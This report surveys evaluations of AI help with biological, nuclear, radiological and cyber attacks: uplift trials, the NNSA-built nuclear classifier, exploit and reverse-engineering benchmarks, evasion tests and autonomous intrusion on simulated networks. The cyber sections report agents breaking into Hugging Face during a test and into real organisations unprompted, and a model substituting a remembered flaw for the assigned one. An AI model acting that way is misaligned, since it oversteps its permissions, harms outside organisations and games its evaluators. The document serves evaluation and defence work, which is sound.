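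Commercial experience gives little sign of a large effect so far. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and only 1% in the laboratory, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. The leaders' companies employed trained staff, so the survey can't show how much AI would help a beginner. Companies are also starting to sell access to automated laboratories, where customers need less manual skill but the company can check their orders.

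### What is known about trained scientists

Trained scientists might gain more from AI than novices. They already know how to handle samples, can ask better questions, and are more likely to spot a wrong answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone who has grown bacteria for years but never worked with viruses might need to learn only what is different about viruses. But experts can also do more without help, which leaves less room for improvement.

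The available studies of people with PhD-level training all use written work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that PhD-level participants with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet on a protocol for reconstructing a virus. The company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders didn't consider any plan fully viable.

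These gains are larger than those in OpenAI's 2024 study, in which experts also gained more than students. The trials don't establish that experts generally gain more than novices, because each used different tasks and models. AI can also mislead specialists. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, graduate-trained biologists tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar hazard, and those with a model did slightly worse than those without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but several errors came from false statements by the models.

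A novice may want to know how to carry out a known procedure, while an expert may need help deciding what to try next, which current models seem to do poorly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and the best agents met about 41% of the criteria for the next step. The marking compares the agents' choices with what the laboratory actually decided, so a different but equally good choice could lose points.

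Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that a laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ a lot in ability, but random assignment can deal with that if the groups are large enough. Righetti wants researchers to start testing designs for such trials now.

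### Why trials lag behind the models

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The AI group got GPT-5 in August, for the last two weeks of the eight-week study, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final days, so most of the work relied on older models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The results appeared in February 2026, and by the end of that year the tested models were more than a year older than the ones in use.

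Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial each time. Righetti proposes separate trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. If a trial found a problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one whose weights it had already published.

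The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. It also took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than funding, and that adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

Even an up-to-date trial could underestimate what people will eventually do with a model. Participants had four hours of training, whereas a determined person could spend months learning to use the model, and other developers may build tools that make it more useful. The trial could also overestimate success outside the study, since the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory.

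If the Active Site trial were repeated with newer models and 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, about 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had. A longer trial might need fewer people, because more of them in both groups would have time to finish.

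## What is publicly known about AI help with nuclear and radiological weapons?

There is far less public evidence on nuclear weapons than on biological weapons. US government specialists began testing Anthropic's models in secret in 2024, and Anthropic did not disclose what they found. OpenAI ran unclassified tests on o1, an older model, but warned that it couldn't assess some steps in making a weapon. The main reason to think AI gives ordinary people little help is that a chatbot can't supply the nuclear material or the factories. That argument is weaker for governments that already have both, and for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

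### Why private evaluators can't write a realistic test

In biology, evaluators could pay virologists to write hard questions and give novices harmless cells to practise on. A private American group that tried to do the same for nuclear weapons would face restrictions under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Under the Act, however, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if they worked it out alone from public sources. Anyone who passes it on can face a fine or prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that others will use it to do so.

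An answer key for a realistic test could therefore become classified as soon as somebody wrote it, and so could a correct answer from the model. The evaluators would also need weapons specialists to tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and those specialists usually can't discuss what they know outside secure facilities.

Using only public sources might not solve the problem. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland wrote a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on interviews and public information. The government argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time, and a court temporarily blocked publication. Language models are good at combining scattered sources in this way. Zhang and Henderson think a developer could well be liable if its model did so, though the 1979 ruling doesn't bind other courts.

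Evaluators can still ask about reactor physics or other openly taught subjects, but correct answers to questions that are safer to publish give less evidence about whether the model could help with a weapon.

### What the US government has tested

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has the specialists and secure computers that private evaluators lack. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and Anthropic later wrote that the evaluations were continuing.

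The general method is public knowledge. Experts red-team the model, which means they try to get dangerous information out of it. Anthropic's public accounts don't give the number of attempts, the success rate or any comparison with what the experts could do without Claude. Red-teaming alone can't measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it.

Newer government tests are just as hard to assess. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing framework is confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI has said it submitted Astra, but outsiders can't tell whether the review covered nuclear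 weapons.

OpenAI also has an agreement with the US national laboratories that gives about 15,000 scientists access to its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, some of the work concerns nuclear security, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances review uses of the models and advise on AI safety. The agreement puts OpenAI in contact with people who could judge a model's answers, but the announcement contained no test results.

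There are good reasons to keep detailed results secret, since a list of the weapons problems a model solves would help anyone building a weapon. The government could still reveal which models it has tested, when, and whether any exceeded a level of help set in advance.

### What the nuclear classifier and war games measure

After a year of red-teaming, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into these two groups, and has published exact figures for this safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's launch in August 2025.

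To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures also reveal what kind of test it was. Every mistake was a missed worrying prompt, so if *w* is the share of worrying prompts in the test:

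0.052 × *w* = 0.038, which gives *w* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore worrying. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have a reasonable chance of flagging none of those 80.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters a lot in real use, because worrying conversations are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are worrying and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the worrying conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

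Anthropic saw false alarms when it used the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. Some came from conversations about events in the Middle East. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

None of this measures how well Claude can answer questions about nuclear weapons, since the classifier could correctly flag a dangerous question that Claude could not answer. The decision to build the classifier doesn't show what NNSA found either, because Anthropic might have built it after worrying results or simply as a precaution.

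War-game studies are also easy to confuse with capability evaluations. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark, developed with CSIS, that tests how models answer questions about nuclear policy. The scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) concern escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. They test a model's propensities, such as how often it recommends escalation, which matter if a government asks it for advice in a crisis. They don't measure whether the model could help someone build a bomb.

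### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's system card for o1 describes a set of unclassified tests on nuclear and radiological weapons. One has 87 multiple-choice questions that require expert and tacit knowledge, connecting different fields, and calculations. On another test, o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%, but this comparison doesn't show how close either model came to a weapons specialist.

OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It said that not using classified information had limited its ability to assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy. The conclusion was also about o1 with its safeguards in place, so it doesn't show what the model could do without them. o1 is several generations older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

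Until April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework had a single tracked category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now lists nuclear and radiological threats as a "Research Category", for which the company works on better threat models and tests and shares summaries of its findings where feasible. For tracked categories, the company sets capability thresholds and tests every major new model against them.

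OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a potential for severe harm. The harm must also be one that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI justified the change partly by arguing that a nuclear weapon is difficult to build, since it takes classified knowledge, fissile material (the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and specialised equipment. It also argued that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The physical obstacles are a reason to think the risk is low, but the limits on study only leave the risk uncertain, because they would apply equally to a very dangerous model.

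OpenAI still builds safeguards against requests for help with nuclear and radiological weapons and tests how well its models refuse those requests, but the tests don't measure how much the models could help.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists nuclear and radiological attacks among the risks it covers. But its levels for rating a model's ability name only biological and chemical threats, so there is no stated point at which help with a nuclear weapon would raise a model's rating. OpenAI's biology tests can't fill this gap, just as they can't for chemistry.

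The arrangement may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, though the reason was Astra's ability to attack computer systems.

Anthropic says it turned to NNSA because a private company will struggle to evaluate nuclear risks alone. This means people who know the right answers test the model, but the public cannot check the results.

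### Is nuclear material the real barrier?

In his CSIS guide, Carter Musheno considers nuclear weapons by far the most physically and institutionally difficult area he covers. A model can't give an ordinary user enriched uranium, precision manufacturing or a functioning weapons programme.

An invented example shows why access to fissile material matters. Suppose a small group has a one-in-a-million chance of getting enough material, and a 10% chance of producing a workable design if it does. If an AI model raises the chance of a workable design to 90%, the group's overall chance of success rises from 1 in 10 million to 9 in 10 million. Success is then nine times as likely but still extremely unlikely. For a government that already has the material, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from 10% to 90%.

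History offers some support for the argument. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson expect models to come closer to the legal limits as they match the abilities of physics students like him. But a student got that far half a century ago, and no private group has built a nuclear weapon since, so a lack of basic design information was probably not the main obstacle.

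Nobody built Phillips's design, so his case doesn't show that it would have worked. OpenAI says that the knowledge needed for a working weapon is substantial and still secret. A model that could reconstruct that knowledge would remove a real barrier, but a builder would still need the nuclear material.

### Governments with nuclear programmes

A country with reactors, trained engineers and advanced industry has already overcome many of the physical obstacles to building nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) examines how AI might change the risk that such countries build them. In Musheno's summary, the concern is that AI lowers the barriers of technical and tacit knowledge, helps with procurement, and perhaps makes secret work harder to detect.

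In Allison and Herzog's mathematical model, AI quickly shortens design work, but physics and the rate at which facilities can process material limit the total gain. This resembles Amdahl's law in AI research. If design takes two years of a ten-year programme and the other steps have to wait for it, even instant design would save only two years.

They treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random at some average rate. If that rate is λ per year, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is

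1 − e^(−λ*T*)

With an invented rate of 0.02 per year, the chance over 20 years is about 33%. Doubling the rate raises it to about 55%. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that real decisions are less independent than this calculation assumes, since one country's weapons programme can prompt a rival to start its own.

Their six scenarios include one in which AI stops improving at about the level of a capable graduate student. They also consider the possibility that models produce original science, which would allow much larger gains. Risk rises steeply in their model if better detection technology is delayed beyond about three years. The scenarios can show which assumptions matter, but they aren't evidence that any existing AI system has sped up a weapons programme.

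A government with its own nuclear scientists may need AI less than a novice would. The likely benefit is saving time or needing fewer people, which could make a secret programme easier to hide. Refusals by commercial chatbots would offer limited protection, because a government could run a model with published weights on its own computers.

AI can also help inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring its use for analysing satellite images and the data that countries report. Musheno worries that commercial AI will improve faster than international monitoring, which depends on slower institutions. OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk includes speeding up a weapons programme "while remaining undetected". A trial with novices would not measure this risk, so testing for it would require specialists to work on realistic problems in a classified facility, with and without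 a model.

### Radiological weapons

The argument that materials are hard to obtain is weakest for radiological weapons. They don't require fissile material, an enrichment plant or a nuclear chain reaction, and hospitals and industry already use radioactive sources. Security around those sources and the danger of handling them are still obstacles.

Radiological weapons would do much less damage than nuclear ones, so OpenAI gives priority to research on nuclear risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A radiological attack could plausibly exceed the lower threshold without coming near the higher one, particularly if a city had to close and clean up a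 large area.

OpenAI tested o1 on radiological and nuclear weapons together and drew one conclusion about both. A useful evaluation would score the two separately, because a model that barely improves a novice's chance of building a nuclear bomb might still help with a simpler radiological device.

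## How well can AI systems find and exploit software flaws?

Computer attacks are much easier to test than nuclear weapons, because evaluators can install real software on an isolated machine and let a model attack it. The leading models now do very well in these tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got full marks on a test of its ability to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and it found previously unreported flaws in widely used software. But it scored only 39% on flaws too recent for it to have read about, and it was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

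### The skills and how evaluators test them

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't, such as run the attacker's code. Writing an exploit is often harder than finding the flaw, because many flaws only make a program crash, and modern software has defences to stop attackers from turning a crash into anything worse.

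Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without the source code its programmers wrote. Evasion, or avoiding detection, means attacking without setting off security software or alerting the people who watch a network.

Many tests use capture-the-flag tasks, which come from competitions between security specialists. The organisers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a vulnerable system, and anyone who retrieves it has solved the task. A program can check the answer instantly. The drawback is that the organisers have usually planted the flaw themselves, so there is certain to be something to find.

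Older sets of these tasks are no longer useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal set and another test, CVE-Bench, because both were saturated. Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from past competitions, is also saturated. People also publish solutions after competitions, so models may have been trained on them.

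### UK AISI's narrow tasks

UK AISI has 96 "narrow" tasks that test specific skills, such as reverse engineering or attacking a website, and sorts them by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the numbers for the 70 tasks it uses to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Typical background | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
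| Technical non-expert | technical work, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | about 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | more than 10 years | 8 |

On the expert tasks, UK AISI measured 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026. The gap is within the margin of error, since one extra success in 35 attempts would produce it. The 70-task set also has so few expert tasks that each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score, so the score depends heavily on which tasks are chosen.

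### How fast the cyber time horizon has grown

UK AISI also uses its narrow tasks to calculate a time horizon, like METR's for software work but at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months (a 2.8-fold increase per year). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months (nearly sixfold per year). Leaving out any single model moves that estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

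Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, got a similar result using its own tests and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's estimate of the doubling time as 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019.

The newest models' actual horizons are much harder to determine. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In its tests on simulated networks it allows up to 100 million, and models would probably still improve with more. The low limit keeps results comparable over time, but it understates what models can do. Newer models gain more from a higher limit, so the low one probably understates their abilities the most and makes the trend look slower than it is.

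Without the limit, the models would solve too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth when AISI removed the limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't tell at what length these models would start to fail.

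Six tasks are also too few to establish 80% reliability at that length. A model that could solve only 80% of all the eight-to-twelve-hour tasks AISI might have chosen would still solve all of a random six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest.

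### Turning known flaws into exploits

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without their production safeguards on several newer benchmarks. The scores below come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | exploit known browser flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | exploit known flaws in many programs | 30.3% | 42.4% |
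| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | exploit recently disclosed browser flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | reverse engineer private programs | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | find flaws in browser software | 79.1% | 85.4% |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the official fix, and has five attempts. If it runs code of its own choice in any attempt, it gets full credit. Otherwise its credit is the share of 16 milestones that it achieved across the five attempts. The first milestone is reaching the faulty code.

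GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of flaws the model fully exploited. A model that exploited 30 of the 41 flaws and got halfway on the other 11 would score about 87%, despite fully exploiting only 73%. A score of 100% doesn't mean that a model succeeds every time either, because a model that succeeds in 60% of attempts at a flaw has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Still, Astra got 100% even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the benchmark can't measure further improvement.

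ExploitGym is broader and has stricter scoring. It contains 869 challenges, of which 502 involve ordinary programs, 181 involve V8 and 186 involve the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It receives no partial credit, and a separate AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. Astra solved 42.4% of the challenges, or about 368, roughly 105 more than Sol. In OpenAI's comparison, the version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards scored about the same as Sol. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes testing each flaw with and without standard defences so researchers can see how much those defences still help.

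Astra got full marks on ExploitBench but less than half on ExploitGym. This is odd because OpenAI, in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, calls ExploitBench the harder test, since more of the browser's defences stay on and the model gets less information. The scoring rules probably explain part of the difference, and Astra's memory of published flaws may explain some of the rest. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and used that instead. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject this kind of substitution.

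OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI tested Astra on a revised version that stays offline throughout each run.

Newer models have gone further. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model available only to approved users, which scored 48.5% on ExploitGym (Radar Digital, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, 2026). If the test settings were the same, it solved about 50 more challenges than Astra. OpenAI also describes GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable released models for cybersecurity (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

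### Guarding against memorised answers

Security researchers often publish detailed accounts of how they exploited a flaw. A model trained on such an account may reproduce the exploit without being able to exploit anything new. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites this concern as the reason for building a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends.

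The new set has 20 serious V8 flaws from 13 releases of Chrome. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, but according to a footnote, Sol often hit the benchmark's limit of 300 turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result). When Sol hit the limit less often, it scored 11.5%, so Astra's score was about 3.4 times Sol's, rather than seven times. Either way, the improvement from Sol to Astra is large on flaws that neither model could have memorised.

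The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much of Astra's earlier score came from memory, because the new test is also stricter. The model must use the specified flaw to run its own code, and partial progress no longer counts. Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules, so 100% may be out of reach. The 20 flaws are also a small sample, and all are in one piece of software.

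During this test Astra also found and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Nobody had published these flaws, so Astra couldn't have memorised exploits for them. The test required only exploits of known flaws, so Astra found the new ones as a means to another goal. This is strong evidence that it can combine finding and exploiting flaws in real software. The result doesn't show how often Astra would find a zero-day in a program it was asked to search, and the test used V8, one of the programs researchers have written about most.

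SRE-Bench avoids memorisation differently. It uses 262 compiled programs derived from 19 that its developers wrote privately, and a model has to meet six objectives to solve a task. With four attempts per task, Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If its failures had been bad luck, four attempts should have brought it to about 96%:

1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 0.96

Sol was therefore failing many of the same tasks each time, and more attempts wouldn't have helped much. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, including nearly all of those Sol kept failing. That score nearly saturated a benchmark that OpenAI had only just adopted.

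### Finding unknown flaws in real software

A test of whether a model can find software flaws needs a reliable way to check that it found the right one. SEC-Bench Pro covers 183 confirmed flaws in two browser engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public scoring program couldn't always trace a crash to its cause, so it added an AI agent that checks the cause more carefully.

Sandbox Bench, another OpenAI test, has 22 challenges on software similar to what the company uses to contain its own models. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded at 10 challenges and Sol at 1.

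Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for offensive abilities, has a much larger test of this kind called FrontierCyber, with 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a goal, such as reading protected data, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a solution in advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

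| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's successes included finding a zero-day in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It also found one on an up-to-date mobile phone that let an app change text messages when the app only had permission to read them.

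The improvement seems to have come suddenly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found, and that Sol's successes cost about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly more. A successful run with Astra cost roughly a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

The difficulty ratings don't predict the models' results very well. Sol did about equally badly on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Failing every Elite challenge is therefore weaker evidence of a limit on a model's ability than the label suggests. There are also only seven Elite challenges, so a model able to solve 30% of such challenges would fail all seven about 8% of the time.

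Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place, but OpenAI's own experts reported different results. They gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and up to 64 helper agents, but no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, though on a version that turned out to lack some of the normal defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

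These results are compatible because the targets and resources differed. Irregular's browser challenge, for instance, ran without the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so Astra's exploit wouldn't have been enough against a normal browser. OpenAI's result shows that Astra can defeat at least some hardened software when it has the source code and plenty of computing power. Irregular's result is better evidence of how often a model succeeds across many products, and most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI hasn't named its two targets because people may still be running unpatched versions, so outsiders can't check how well protected the targets were.

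Irregular also tests longer attacks with several stages. Astra completed 9 of these 10 scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol.

### Avoiding detection

Irregular's third suite, Atomic Challenges, has 22 short tasks in three areas. Astra succeeded in every attempt at finding and exploiting flaws, and Sol in 85%. In simulated network attacks, Astra again succeeded in every attempt, and Sol in 94%. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

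Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. Both unsolved tasks must have been about evasion, since it never failed in the other two areas. With so few tasks, a small improvement in evasion could easily go unnoticed. But the other skills improved a lot between the same two models, so evasion doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get better at writing exploits. One possible reason is that a model gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit worked, but often gets none on whether it set off an alarm.

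There is little other public evidence on evasion. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SRE-Bench don't score models on staying unnoticed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that even the hardened simulated network that two Astra models broke into in UK AISI's latest tests had automated protection but no human defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that those results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

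### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers can't monitor or block attackers who use an open-weight model, since anyone can download it and run it privately. AISI therefore measures how long it takes open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of the best closed ones.

In mid-2026, open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model in the comparison, the Chinese GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks. On simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

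Open-weight models were also cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 on tasks for which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts, which might make up for some of the difference in ability.

The measured lag covers only abilities that closed models had before the jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, an open-weight model would match Astra between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that UK AISI thinks comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. But AISI warns that the past lag doesn't predict whether open-weight developers can reproduce the recent jumps, which may have needed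 unpublished training methods or more computing power.

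## Can AI systems break into a whole network without human help?

AI systems can now take over a whole simulated company network by themselves, even one with fairly good security. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had done this in every run that wasn't interrupted. But the network had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a head start. AI agents have also broken into real organisations without anyone telling them to, but nobody knows how often such attacks would succeed.

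### Why a chain of steps is a different ability

Exploiting one flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a network. The flaw may give access to only one computer that holds nothing valuable, and the attacker then has to find a way from there to the next computer, often several times. A model that does well on separate tasks can fail at this because it has to choose among many machines without a hint, keep track of what it found hours ago, and recognise when a route leads nowhere.

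In an April 2025 contest, Hack The Box, a company that trains security staff, gave AI teams and 403 human teams the same challenges. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy ones, about as well as the human teams did, but fell far behind on the final challenges, which took several steps. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports these results, which come from Hack The Box itself. The company was launching a testing service for AI agents at the time.

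As in long laboratory projects, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing an attack. A model can often retry a failed step or find a way around it, but one very hard step can stop every run.

### How evaluators build and score a cyber range

AISI began by adapting puzzles from public hacking competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models and barely represented the monitoring that real attackers face. AISI therefore started building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a realistic layout and a mix of operating systems.

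In most of these ranges, experts plant flaws in the computers and services so that each flaw leads to the next. The attacker starts with access to the network, so a range of this kind doesn't test whether a model could get in from outside. The evaluators give the model a goal and a computing budget, let it work alone, and record how far it gets.

They can then count the runs that reached the final goal, or average the number of steps completed. The average uses information from failed runs, which helps when few runs succeed. But it can mislead, because a model that completes 16 of 32 steps may have done the 16 easiest.

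### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. Another range, Cooling Tower, covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

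According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failures averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

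| Model | AISI's result published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The GPT-5.5 result comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the May results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

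It's tempting to conclude from the two Mythos Preview results on The Last Ones that the newer version was twice as good. But ten runs are very few. If a model has a fixed chance *p* of completing the range, and its runs are independent, the chance of exactly *k* completions in ten runs is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. A model with a constant 45% chance of completing each run would get exactly 3 completions about 17% of the time and exactly 6 about 16% of the time, so the same ability could easily produce either result.

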